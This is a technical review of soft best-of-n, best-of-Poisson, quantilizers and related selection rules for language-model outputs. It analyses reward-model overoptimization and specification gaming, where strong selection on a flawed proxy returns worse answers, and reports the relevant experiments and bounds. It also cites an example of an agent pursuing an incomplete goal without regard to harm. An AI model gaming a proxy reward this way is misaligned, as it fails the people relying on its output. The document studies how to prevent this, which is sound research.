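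Near the maximum of a smooth objective, a small displacement lowers its value by an amount proportional to the displacement squared. A small error in the reward estimate therefore causes regret of about β/2 times the variance of the error. At β = 3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the regret is about 0.015, and halving the error cuts it to about a quarter. In the bounds of Aminian and colleagues, halving all errors only halves the error term.

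The difference matters most for a learner that keeps receiving noisy measurements of the true reward. If its uncertainty after t rounds is about 1/√t, then over 10,000 rounds the uncertainties add up to about 200, but their squares add up to only about 10. This is why total regret in tilted sampling can grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, while standard bounds for finding the single best action grow with the square root.

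These results require a fixed β. If the learner uses its current reward estimate without adjustment, the bound also contains a factor of exp(βC), where C is the range of the rewards. With C = 1, this factor is about 20 at β = 3 and 22,000 at β = 10. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh avoid it by sampling from an optimistic estimate or a randomly drawn plausible one, both of which lead the learner to test answers whose rewards are uncertain more often.

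Soft best-of-n with a fixed reward model receives no such measurements, so the reward model's errors don't shrink with use. Also, the loss grows with the square of the error only for the objective with the KL penalty. The expected true reward alone changes in direct proportion to a small error, by about β times the covariance of the error and the true reward under the target. A learner with zero regret can still return many poor answers, because the target keeps some probability on every answer the reference policy can write.

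## Setting the temperature or the number of candidates

The right β and n depend on where the reward model goes wrong, which can't be determined from its scores alone. Setting them therefore requires a sample of answers with known true rewards, or at least with labels from a judge more reliable than the reward model. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives general guidance on temperature, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. For any fixed pool of more than two candidates, the error is lowest at an intermediate temperature, and that temperature rises as the reward model's criteria move away from the true ones.

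### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues propose a tuning method called HedgeTune, which searches for the point where stronger selection stops helping:

1. Collect answers from the reference policy and record the proxy score and the true reward of each.
2. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
3. Pick a trial value of the parameter and estimate the slope of the expected true reward there. The parameter can be n, β for a pool of fixed size, or the rate μ of best-of-Poisson, which has its own section below.
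4. Adjust the parameter by a standard root-finding method, such as bisection, until the slope is zero. For best-of-n, round to a whole number.

For best-of-n, the slope is the average of t(u)·(1/n + log u) over the winner's distribution, where t(u) is the average true reward at percentile u. For best-of-Poisson, it is the average of t(u)·(u − 1 + u/(1 + μu)). For soft selection, it is the average within-pool covariance of true reward and score, which the program estimates by simulating many pools for each trial β.

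The earlier toy reward, u¹²(1 − u), shows the search at work. Khalaf and colleagues scale it so that its peak, at the 92nd percentile, equals 1. Best-of-n then has an average true reward of

n / ( C·(n + 12)·(n + 13) ), with C ≈ 0.0294

The slope is zero where n² = 12 × 13, so n ≈ 12.5, and the whole numbers on either side do equally well.

For soft selection, the algorithm in the paper's main text differs from the one in its appendix. The main-text version draws an answer with its softmax probability and then multiplies by that probability again. This makes the estimated slope positive even if all answers have the same positive true reward, so adding a constant to every true reward would change the recommended β. The appendix version averages the covariances directly and doesn't have this problem.

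### Why a zero slope can mislead

A β where the slope is zero is the best setting only if the curve has a single peak. As the three-answer example showed, the true reward under soft selection can fall and then rise as β grows. Bisection between a small and a large β would then find the lowest point of the curve, which is the worst setting in the range. In the known example with percentile scores, this lowers the true reward very little, but the loss could be larger for other reward curves.

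A mix of easy and hard prompts can produce two peaks, so a search that starts near β = 0 may stop at the lower one. Bisection may also be unable to start, because it needs slopes of opposite sign at the two ends of its range, and a curve with one peak and one trough can rise at both ends.

Sampling noise adds false roots to the estimated slope. When β is well above n, soft selection almost always returns the top candidate, so the curve is nearly flat and a small sampling error is enough to flip the slope's estimated sign. Khalaf and colleagues report that standard estimators became numerically unstable for soft selection.

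It is safer to estimate the true reward itself at many settings and take the highest. For best-of-n, Gui and colleagues do this with an exact formula. If K labelled answers to a prompt are sorted from the lowest score to the highest, the answer in position j wins a random pool of n with probability

C(j−1, n−1) / C(K, n),

where C(a, b) counts the ways to choose b items from a. Suppose four answers, in order of rising score, have true rewards of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3. The averages for n = 1 to 4 are 0.50, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.30, so n = 2 is best. One set of labelled answers thus gives an unbiased estimate for every n up to its size. It can't show what happens beyond that size.

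The same labels can also be used to tune soft selection. Gui and colleagues compute the expected true reward Σ pᵢtᵢ at 11 values of β from 0 to 64 and keep the β with the highest result, with no root-finding. This takes little computation because the answers, scores and labels are already available.

### What the calibration assumes about new prompts

HedgeTune needs true rewards only once, before deployment. This works if the reference policy and reward model stay the same and the relation between percentile and true reward is the same for later prompts.

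Changing only the reference policy can change whether a reward model helps or hurts. On the programming task where Gui and colleagues found failures, the effect of the reward model Eurus-RM-7B depended on which language model wrote the answers. The top-scoring eighth of Llama-3-8B's answers were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average, while the top-scoring eighth of Claude 3 Haiku's were correct 12.7 points less often. Going from the best n to n = 32 lowered accuracy by 1.1 points with Llama and 17.8 with Claude. The other five reward models that failed on this task also helped with some language models and hurt with others. A temperature or n calibrated on Llama's answers would therefore have been a poor choice for Claude's.

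The best β also depends on the objective. In the robot-control tests of *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models*, no single β was best for both of the paper's metrics under every type of error.

HedgeTune requires a true reward for every candidate in its sample, so labels are the main expense. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose n with only one labelled answer per prompt, such as a logged answer that a user has rated, in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*. They estimate the logged answer's percentile u by drawing more answers to the same prompt, which need no labels. Best-of-n multiplies the likelihood of an answer at that percentile by n·u^(n−1), so they weight each logged reward by this factor and take the average to estimate the reward best-of-n would have earned.

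One way to reduce the noise is to predict the reward of every answer and use the labels to correct the predictions. The corrected estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are poor. In a synthetic test at n = 256, the predictions alone were off by 0.369 on average, and the corrected estimate by 0.003.

Large n remains hard to evaluate because a few answers near the top of the ranking carry most of the weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 labelled prompts are equivalent to about 234 equally weighted ones at n = 8 but only about 8 at n = 256. The method of Schweisthal and colleagues covers only best-of-n, but the same reweighting would work for the tilted distribution. The effective sample size for the same 1,000 prompts would then be about 600 at β = 3 and 200 at β = 10, so mild softening is much easier to evaluate than a large n.

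Schweisthal and colleagues also suggest a cautious way to choose n. For each n, they compute a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single draw, adjusted for the number of values tried. They then choose the n with the highest bound, or n = 1 if no bound is positive. With enough data, the chance of doing worse than a single draw is at most the chosen error rate. They tested this rule on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using Qwen3.5-4B and a reward model that was misleading at large n. The rule led to harmful choices less often than taking the n with the highest estimated improvement. HedgeTune provides no such measure of uncertainty.

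### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n has two parameters to set, n and β. Khalaf and colleagues propose an alternative, best-of-Poisson, with only one, μ. It draws a random number N from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates 1 + N candidates and returns the one with the highest score. The extra candidate ensures that there is something to return when N is 0.

As with best-of-n, the winner's percentile lies below x only if every candidate's does. This has probability x for the guaranteed candidate and x^N for the others. For a Poisson number, the average of x^N is

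Σ e^(−μ)·μᵏ/k! · xᵏ = e^(−μ)·e^(μx) = e^(μ(x−1))

The probability that the winner lies below x is therefore x·e^(μ(x−1)), and differentiating gives the density:

(1 + μx)·e^(μ(x−1))

For percentile scores, the tilted distribution has a density proportional to e^(βx), which is nearly the same shape as best-of-Poisson's. Khalaf and colleagues match the two distributions' average percentiles and report that best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the reference policy is then at most 0.007 nats larger than the tilted distribution's. But their formula gives a maximum difference of about 0.0007 nats, at μ between 3 and 4. At μ = 3, best-of-Poisson draws four candidates on average and closely approximates the tilted distribution with β ≈ 4.1.

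A small change removes the gap altogether. Draw N from a Poisson distribution with mean β, draw again if it is zero, and return the best of N candidates. The probability that the winner lies below x is then

(e^(βx) − 1) / (e^β − 1),

which is exactly the tilted distribution for percentile scores. This takes about 3.2 candidates on average at β = 3 and 10 at β = 10. Soft best-of-n needs about 7 and 40 for a guaranteed divergence of at most 0.1 from the same target. The program doesn't even have to compute percentiles, because picking the best of N uses only the ranking.

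The equivalence holds only for percentile scores. With raw scores, the tilted distribution depends on the gaps between scores, which do not affect best-of-Poisson. The varying number of candidates can also be inconvenient. At μ = 12, about one prompt in 50 needs more than 20.

### Softening against drawing fewer candidates

The exact version of best-of-Poisson partly answers whether to soften the selection or draw fewer candidates. Soft selection on percentiles with unlimited candidates is the same as best-of-n with a randomly chosen n, so its expected true reward is an average of the values that best-of-n reaches at different n. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so this kind of softening never beats the best fixed n in expected true reward, whatever the reward model's errors.

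The toy reward shows how much is at stake:

| Rule | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| Single draw | 0.187 |
| Best-of-12 or best-of-13 | 0.679 |
| Best-of-20 | 0.643 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.268 |
| Soft, unlimited candidates, β = 12 | 0.663 |
| Soft, unlimited candidates, β = 13.5 (its best) | 0.666 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 12.4 (its best) | 0.667 |
| Soft best-of-100, β ≈ 14 | about 0.67 |
| Soft best-of-20, β = 30 | about 0.69 |

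If the number of candidates is already fixed at 100, softening raises the true reward from 0.268 to about 0.67, but best-of-12 does slightly better.

The last row is an exception to the general pattern, since a moderately large pool with a fairly high β beats every fixed n. This can happen because a finite pool isn't equivalent to best-of-n with a random n. A pool of 20 usually contains several answers near the 92nd percentile, where the toy reward peaks, and softening often returns a good answer other than the top one. About 2.4% of the returned answers fall below the 80th percentile, compared with 6.9% for best-of-12. The gain over best-of-12 is about 0.015 and requires eight more candidates and two well-chosen parameters.

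Lowering n and tuning β work about equally well on real data. Gui and colleagues compared them on their 65 combinations of reward model and task. They chose the settings on half of the prompts, measured the results on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The first method lowered n only if the four top-scoring answers had been correct less often than average on the prompts used to choose the settings. The second kept all 32 answers and tuned β on percentile scores.

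| Gain in accuracy over best-of-32 (percentage points) | Smaller n | Soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| All 65 combinations | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| The 6 where top-scoring answers were worse than average | 9.24 | 9.16 |

Over all 65 combinations, the difference between the methods was within the margin of error. Most of the average gain came from the six problem cases. In four of those six, accuracy fell as soon as n rose above 1, so both methods helped mainly by switching selection off. A smaller n also has the practical advantage of requiring fewer generated answers.

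Softening has a clearer advantage when raw score gaps carry information that the ranking lacks, as in the earlier example where faulty answers scored only slightly above good ones. It also helps when the number of candidates is fixed for other reasons, or when changing n by whole numbers adjusts the selection too coarsely.

### The case for a deterministic choice

The main objection to soft selection is that it is random. For a given pool, the expected true reward is Σ pᵢtᵢ, the average of the candidates' true rewards tᵢ weighted by their selection probabilities pᵢ. A weighted average can't exceed its largest value, so choosing at random can't do better than always choosing the candidate with the highest tᵢ. The true rewards of new answers are unknown, but the same argument applies to the best available estimates. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*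 uses this reasoning in a proof that compares best-of-n with a randomized rule on the same pool and under the same estimated reward.

This doesn't support best-of-n, which picks the highest proxy score rather than the highest estimated true reward. If labels show that answers at the 92nd percentile are better than those at the 99th, the deterministic rule should pick the one at the 92nd. With the toy reward, when the curve t(u) is known, picking the candidate with the highest value on it reaches about 0.83 with 12 candidates and over 0.99 with 100, and adding candidates always helps.

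The objection applies especially to HedgeTune, which already has the labeled calibration data needed to estimate t(u) but uses them only to set one parameter.

There may be too few labelled answers to estimate a success rate for each band of scores. If 1,000 labelled answers are spread over 100 percentile bands, each band has ten, and the standard error of its success rate is up to 0.16. Picking the band with the highest estimate then risks another winner's curse. A single β is much easier to estimate. This favours a simple rule, but the rule needn't be random. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n also has only one parameter, and so does a rule that discards the top few percent of scores and takes the best of the rest.

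Not knowing where the errors are is another reason to randomize, but only for a user who wants protection against the worst case, not one who wants the best average under a given set of beliefs. Suppose a pool has two candidates that look equally good, and one of them is worthless. If the errors fall at random, picking either one gives the same average result as tossing a coin. But any fixed rule could be wrong every time if the reward model's flaw happens to match it, whereas the coin is right half the time whatever the flaw.

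Randomness can also help when the same fixed rule must handle both prompts where the scores are right and prompts where they are wrong. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* gives an example of this kind in its appendix. Each question has two possible answers. The model's log-odds favor the right answer by 3 on half of the questions and the wrong answer by 1 on the other half. Always taking the favored answer is right 50% of the time. Drawing at random, with the log-odds multiplied by 0.83, is right 61% of the time, because the model is less confident when it is wrong. If labels revealed this pattern, a deterministic rule that reversed the model's choice whenever its confidence was low would be right every time.

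Finally, a user may want fidelity to the reference policy or variety for its own sake, for example to get several different suggestions or training data that still resemble the policy's ordinary output. With a penalty for KL divergence, the objective is no longer linear in the probabilities, and the best rule is the softmax. Using it may reduce the true reward.

### Calibrating several models at once

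If labels are available, there are better uses for them than setting β alone. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (May 2026), Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino combine the proxy reward with the reference policy's own probabilities. They select a candidate y with probability proportional to

exp( (α − 1)·log π_ref(y) + β·r(y) )

With α above 1, the rule favors answers that are likely under the reference policy. The term has α − 1 instead of α because the candidates already come from that policy. Unlike ordinary soft selection, the method allows a negative β, which favors low scores. HedgeTune is essentially the special case with α = 1 and β ≥ 0.

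The same formula accommodates any number of models. Each language model contributes the log-probability it assigns to the answer, each reward model contributes its score, and every contribution has its own weight. The acronym stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", after an older technique for combining probability forecasts. Calibration has four steps:

1. Draw n candidates for each calibration prompt. Record every model's score and the true reward of every candidate.
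2. Start with all weights equal to 1.
3. Compute the softmax probabilities and the resulting average true reward. Subtract a small penalty for large weights, if desired.
4. Change the weights in the direction that increases this total most, and repeat step 3. The experiments used 500 rounds.

The weights then stay fixed, and new prompts need no true rewards.

Combining models helps most when their errors are independent. Suppose each model's log-odds in favor of the right answer are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. When there are two possible answers, one such model picks the right one 69% of the time. Four equally weighted models pick it 84% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 74% of the time if the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

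**ScienceQA.** The first experiment used multiple-choice science questions, many with pictures, with two to five options each. The reference policy was LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text. The proxy reward was artificial, so that the researchers could set its accuracy at any level. With so few possible answers, they could compute the target distribution exactly, without a candidate pool. They calibrated on 200 questions and tested on 4,041 others.

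LLaVA alone was right 63.4% of the time when sampled and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer. Following only the proxy is as accurate as the proxy, so it does very badly when the proxy is bad. The calibrated combination generally outperformed both. With β restricted to nonnegative values, its accuracy fell to LLaVA's own as the proxy got worse, and at α = 1 the chosen β dropped to zero once the proxy's accuracy was 40% or less, roughly the level of guessing. With a negative β allowed, accuracy rose again for very bad proxies, because a score that usually favors wrong answers helps to rule them out. Two other models gave similar results.

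This is a favorable test. The artificial proxy has the same error rate on calibration and test questions, so the weights transfer by design.

**GSM8K.** The second experiment used four small language models and no separate reward model. One of the four wrote up to 200 candidates per problem, and all four scored them by average log-probability per token. Calibration used 200 problems and testing used the other 1,119. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over pool sizes from 20 to 200:

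| Model that writes the candidates | Single draw | Strongest best-of-n baseline | Calibrated weights, random choice | Calibrated weights, top candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Picking the candidate with the highest combined score beat picking one at random for all four models, by 0.4 to 2.6 points, though the difference for Phi-3.5-mini is within the error margins. Most of the benefit came from using better scores. With all weights left at 1, picking the top candidate gave only 55.5% for Gemma and 56.0% for Qwen2. For both, calibration gave by far the largest weight to Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four models.

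These results fit the argument for a deterministic choice. Wang and colleagues also show that if the combined score favors the right answer on every question, the average true reward under random selection keeps rising as the weights grow, so the best weights are infinite, which makes the selection deterministic. Deterministic selection can still be much better when the score favors the right answer only on most questions. For example, if the log-odds of the right answer are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, taking the favored answer is right 84% of the time, while sampling in proportion to the probabilities is right only about 70% of the time.

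The evidence covers only two tasks with checkable answers and mostly small models. It also includes no test of hard selection with a badly flawed score, where the calibrated weights no longer fit the new prompts. The randomness of soft selection would be most useful in that situation.

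## What experiments have measured

Few experiments compare soft and hard selection directly. Khalaf and colleagues ran two, one with a proxy they had deliberately distorted and one with proxies they had trained. Aminian and colleagues tested three reward models on questions that invite harmful answers. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) included soft best-of-n as a baseline for their own selection rule.

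| Test | Reference policy | Stand-in for true reward | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted proxy, one Reddit post | Pythia, 1 to 1.4 billion parameters | Scores of a Pythia reward model | n up to 1,000, from 60,000 answers |
| Trained proxies, 800 prompts | Pythia 1.4B | AlpacaRM, a larger reward model | From 12,600 answers per prompt |
| Harmful questions | OLMo-2 1B | GPT-4o as judge | n up to 256 |
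| Mathematics and science questions | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B, Mistral-7B | Answer key | n up to 1,024, from 4,096 answers per prompt |

The largest of these reference policies has 7 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026.

### A proxy inverted at the top

The distorted proxy is the easiest case to interpret, because the researchers knew exactly where its errors were. Khalaf and colleagues proceeded as follows:

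1. A fine-tuned Pythia model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, in which a 23-year-old asks for dating advice after an eight-year relationship.
2. A second Pythia model, trained on people's preferences between summaries, scored them all. These scores served as the true reward.
3. The proxy used the same scores, except that the researchers inverted the top 5, 10, 15 or 20%. Within that group, a better summary received a lower proxy score.
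4. They converted both sets of scores to percentiles, then ran hard selection with n up to 1,000 and soft selection with β between 0 and 20.

Under hard selection, the true reward rose with n and then fell. With only the top 5% inverted, soft selection with the best β gained about 10% over hard selection from roughly n = 50 onwards. "Reward" in this comparison means the chance that the returned summary's true reward is at least 10% higher than that of a randomly chosen summary. If true rewards are percentiles, a summary at percentile t passes this test with probability t/1.1, so even the best summary passes only 91% of the time, and a 10% gain means a 10% higher average percentile.

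A gain of that size is hard to reconcile with the formula in the paper's appendix. Under that formula, the summary with the highest proxy score is the worst one in the inverted group. When the group is the top 5%, that summary is still better in true quality than the other 95%. Hard selection from a very large pool therefore returns summaries near the 95th percentile, and no rule could improve on it by more than 5 or 6%. Either the experiment used a harsher inversion than the formula describes, or the text overstates the gain.

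The comparison also handicaps hard selection, because both methods use the same n. On percentile scores with a large pool, soft selection returns the same distribution of answers as the best of a random number of candidates, and at β = 20 that number averages 20. At n = 1,000, the experiment thus compares best-of-1,000 with something close to best-of-20 or weaker. Khalaf and colleagues mark the best n for hard selection in a separate plot, but they measure the 10% gain against hard selection at the same n.

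The researchers tuned β on the same summaries they used to measure the gain, so the test shows that a suitable β exists for this post but not whether the same β would suit another post.

### Proxies trained on clean and noisy labels

The second test by Khalaf and colleagues is more realistic because the proxy reward's errors come from training. It reuses the answers that Coste and colleagues collected for AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions ranging from creative writing to open-ended questions. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and AlpacaRM scored them.

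Khalaf and colleagues turned these scores into training data by drawing two answers to the same prompt and labelling the one with the higher AlpacaRM score as better. They made training sets of 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 and 80,000 pairs, each in a clean version and a version with 25% label noise. They trained four proxies with 44 million parameters on each of the eight sets, varying only the random seed. The 32 proxies then scored all the answers to 800 prompts.

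The results vary a good deal between training sets:

- With clean labels, overoptimization appeared in runs with 10,000 and 20,000 pairs.
- Label noise made it more pronounced, and so did having fewer training pairs.
- Some proxies were misleading from the start, so that the true reward fell with the first extra candidates. The best settings were then n = 1 or β = 0.
- With noisy labels and 20,000 or 80,000 pairs, there were also runs in which the true reward fell or stayed flat over small and medium n and rose only at large n.

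The last pattern is a problem for anyone who tunes by stopping at the first decline. It is also evidence against the idea that overoptimization is inevitable. Khalaf and colleagues leave the pattern's cause to future work. To explain the effect of training size, they suggest that a proxy trained on few pairs has errors that vary sharply between answers, so a small pool can bring a gain that disappears as the pool grows.

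Where overoptimization occurred, soft selection with a well-chosen β reached the same true reward as hard selection at its best n, then stayed almost level as the pool grew. Khalaf and colleagues don't report that it went higher. The theory predicts this for percentile scores, since soft selection with unlimited candidates can't beat hard selection with the best fixed n.

The flat curve is somewhat useful in practice because a user who has found the right β can draw 10 or 1,000 candidates without much risk, whereas hard selection needs the right n. But finding either setting requires information about the true reward, and once a user knows that hard selection works best at n = 10, drawing 1,000 candidates for soft selection to match that result wastes computation.

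The paper describes no separate set of prompts for checking the chosen β, so when soft best-of-n ties with hard selection at its peak, both methods' settings were chosen with knowledge of the results.

### Weak, medium and strong reward models

Aminian and colleagues varied the quality of the reward model instead of its training data. Their prompts came from AttaQ, a collection of questions meant to provoke harmful answers, and OLMo-2 1B generated the candidate responses. The strong proxy was ArmoRM (8 billion parameters) and the weak one was Beaver (7 billion). An appendix adds a Tulu reward model with 13 billion parameters, which is larger than ArmoRM but worse at this task. The researchers converted the scores to percentiles and tried several values of β for each proxy.

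GPT-4o scored the returned answers from 0 (harmful) to 2 (safe), and these scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, stood in for the true reward. One weakness of this measure is that it covers only harmlessness, so a bare refusal to answer would get full marks. Another is that the printed instructions to the judge define scores of 0, 1 and 2 but end with a request for "1, 2, or 3".

| Proxy | Values of β tested | Approximate range of plotted scores |
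|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B (strong) | 0, 8, 64, 128, 256 | 0.50 to 0.85 |
| Tulu 13B (medium) | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| Beaver 7B (weak) | 0, 2, 8, 100, 128 | 0.48 to 0.52 |

With the weaker reward models, hard selection lost quality at large n, and softening the selection reduced that loss. This is the paper's main experimental finding, and it agrees with the covariance condition.

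The effect is small in absolute terms, however. With Beaver, the whole plot covers a range of about 0.04, equivalent to one answer in 25 changing from harmful to safe, so selection by this proxy neither helped nor hurt much. With ArmoRM the range is nearly nine times as wide, so replacing a poor reward model matters far more than choosing β well for it.

Chance could explain part of a difference this small. If the average covers 1,000 judged answers, its standard error can be as large as 0.016. Choosing the best of several curves also biases the result upward, through the same winner's curse that affects best-of-n. For four curves with independent errors of that size, the best would look better than it is by about 0.016 on average. The real curves share many of their answers, which makes the bias smaller, but Aminian and colleagues chose β by grid search and left cross-validation to future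 work.

The values of β for the medium proxy show how little selection was left after softening. For percentile scores and a large pool, the following table gives the average proxy percentile of the returned answer and the average number of candidates that would produce the same distribution under hard selection:

| β | Average proxy percentile | Equivalent average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
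| 0.1 | 0.508 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.541 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.582 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.657 | 2.31 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 8.00 |

All the softened curves for the Tulu model lie between a single random draw and best-of-2. If such a curve beats best-of-256, one should hardly use this reward model for selection, and drawing one or two candidates would give about the same result with a hundredth of the compute.

At n = 256, neighbouring percentiles are about 1/256 apart. At the upper end of the range, β = 256 therefore makes the top candidate only about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the runner-up. The top candidate is chosen about 63% of the time. Values this large are still moderate for a pool of this size, and the grid for the strong proxy ranges from a random draw to nearly hard selection.

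Aminian and colleagues also ran a pessimistic selection rule on the same task and found it about as good as soft selection, though harder to tune.

### Soft selection as a baseline

In the tests so far, the researchers were trying to show that softening can help. Hsu and colleagues had no such interest, since they wanted to show that their own rule improves on existing ones. They used three sets of questions with known answers:

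- GSM8K, with 1,319 grade-school word problems;
- the college mathematics and college chemistry parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, with about 100 questions each;
- 512 competition problems from MATH.

Three reference policies generated 4,096 answers to every question, and four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters scored them. For each n up to 1,024, the researchers drew pools of n answers and averaged the results over ten trials. They also ran the four reward models on 805 AlpacaFarm prompts, with Pythia 1.4B as the reference policy and AlpacaRM as the true reward.

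Soft selection did poorly at large n. The true reward at first rose with n under every method, but as n grew further it typically fell under both hard and soft selection, while their proxy rewards kept rising. The same happened on AlpacaFarm. Hsu and colleagues therefore class both methods as "optimistic", and report that their adaptive rule kept its gains at large n.

β can explain why this result seems to contradict the flat curves that Khalaf and colleagues found. Hsu and colleagues scale the scores between 0 and 1. With such scores and a fixed β, the output of soft selection converges to a tilted distribution as the pool grows. If the true reward is still falling well past its peak, that distribution must itself favor high scores too strongly for the reward model in question. A smaller β would weaken this preference and would probably have avoided much of the decline.

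The result is therefore good evidence that soft selection is not safe by default, but only weak evidence against using it with a calibrated β. Someone who uses a β taken from another task may get the same rise and fall as with best-of-n.

Sample size limits what one can conclude from individual curves. With about 200 MMLU questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points on GSM8K. The ten trials also draw on the same stored answers. At n = 1,024 each pool uses a quarter of them, so the trials vary less than ten fresh runs would.

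Soft selection can also perform worse than hard selection when the score is good, as it did with the calibrated scores in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*.

### When both methods are tuned

A fair comparison would choose β for soft selection and n for hard selection on one set of prompts, then measure both on another. Tuning n matters because hard selection can look very bad if n is fixed well above the value where it performs best. Schweisthal and colleagues tested hard selection on GSM8K with three reference policies and the reward model OASST-RM-2.1, and found that the selected response's proxy score increased with n, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

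Of the experiments discussed so far, the one by Gui and colleagues comes closest to this standard. The two methods did about equally well in it, including on the programming problems with misleading top scores. The evidence for softening on code is therefore fairly good compared with a fixed pool of 32, but it gives no reason to prefer softening to a smaller pool, which also takes less compute.

The comparison could come out differently for raw scores if the gaps between them are informative. Gui and colleagues tuned β on percentiles, as did Khalaf and colleagues in their synthetic test, so these experiments don't test this.

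It is also unclear how well these results apply to stronger language models. Gao and colleagues found that a larger reference policy hardly moved the peak, but Gui and colleagues found that the same reward model could help with one language model and hurt with another. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes but still make the kind that a reward model fails to detect, and the right β for it could be much lower than these experiments on small models suggest.

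## Other selection rules that hold back from the top score

Soft best-of-n is one of several selection rules that avoid relying entirely on the highest score in the pool. Some rules draw at random from a top-scoring group, or use weights that grow more slowly with the score than the softmax's exponential weights. Others correct the scores and then return the top candidate. Each rule's guarantee depends on its own assumptions about the reward model's errors, and which rule looks best depends largely on those assumptions.

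### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper on AI agents that pursue an incomplete goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market that doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Instead of the best action, a quantilizer takes a random one from the top fraction q of some trusted distribution. Applied to a candidate pool, the rule is:

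1. Draw and score n answers.
2. Keep the qn answers with the highest scores.
3. Return one of them, each with equal probability.

With q = 1/2, the rule returns each of the top two answers half the time from the earlier pool with scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. The softmax at β = 3 returns the top answer most often, but still returns one of the lower two about 17% of the time.

Keeping only the top fraction q of the distribution makes each remaining answer 1/q times as likely. Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times its value under the reference policy, wherever the reward model's errors lie. Soft best-of-n also limits how much more likely an answer can become, but its limit depends on the range of the scores. The quantilizer uses only their ranking, so its limit is the same whatever the range. Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies with the same limit on expected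 harm. If no answer may become more than 1/q times as likely, the expected score is highest when the top-scoring answers are made exactly 1/q times as likely, in order, until their probabilities add up to 1.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) uses the cap to derive a lower bound on expected true reward. Suppose the proxy score is never below the true reward, and exceeds it by at most k on average over the reference policy's answers. Then a quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q. If the proxy score can also fall below the true reward by up to c, the bound drops by a further c(1 − q)/q.

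The guarantee can be tight, as it is for the earlier reward model that ranks the worst 1% of answers at the top. That model underrates every other answer by 0.01, so c = 0.01, and its errors cancel on average, so k = 0. For q = 0.1, the expected percentile is 0.95 and the guarantee is 0.95 − 0.09 = 0.86, which is exactly the true reward the quantilizer achieves.

A quantilizer's guarantee needs a limit on how far the proxy can underrate an answer. Carey shows that without this limit, only imitating the reference distribution has any guarantee. If the limit is instead on how far the proxy can overrate an answer, either pure imitation or pure optimization has the best guarantee, and a quantilizer's is worse.

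Carey tested the rule in three simple games where the proxy was deliberately wrong. In one, Hopper, a one-legged robot was supposed to move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. The quantilizers imitated only the human demonstrations that scored highest on the proxy. In all three games they did better on the true reward than agents trained to maximize the proxy, which learned to exploit it. They clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only one of the three with a theoretical guarantee.

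Repeated use weakens a quantilizer's protection. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses each of three reasoning steps, a particular sequence can become up to 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilization also needs a trustworthy base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where such a distribution would come from. For a language model, the obvious candidate is the reference policy, but the quantilizer inherits its common faults.

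*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that optimizing less is unlikely to be worth the lost performance for AI agents, because it limits their planning and execution uniformly. The same objection applies to a fixed q or β, because either one holds back as much on prompts where the reward model is right as on prompts where it is wrong.

### Clipped linear weights

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume only that the proxy's root mean squared error under the reference policy is some small ε. Nothing is known about where the errors are. If scores lie between 0 and 1, they show that the regret of best-of-n is at most of order

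C·log(1/ε)/n + √n·ε

Here C is the coverage of the comparison policy, meaning its average likelihood ratio to the reference policy. The first term shrinks with n because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows with n because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can increase the average error by a factor of up to √n.

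Errors can do this much damage if, for example, the reward model overrates a fraction 1/n of the answers by √n·ε and ranks them above all the others. The root mean squared error is then ε, and best-of-n returns one of these answers about 63% of the time. With ε = 0.01, the model overrates 1% of the answers by 0.1 when n = 100, and 0.04% of the answers by 0.5 when n = 2,500.

The construction uses a different reward model for each n. The theorem therefore shows that the worst case gets worse as n grows, but it doesn't show that a given reward model leads to worse choices at larger n. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, for example, the true reward keeps rising as n grows.

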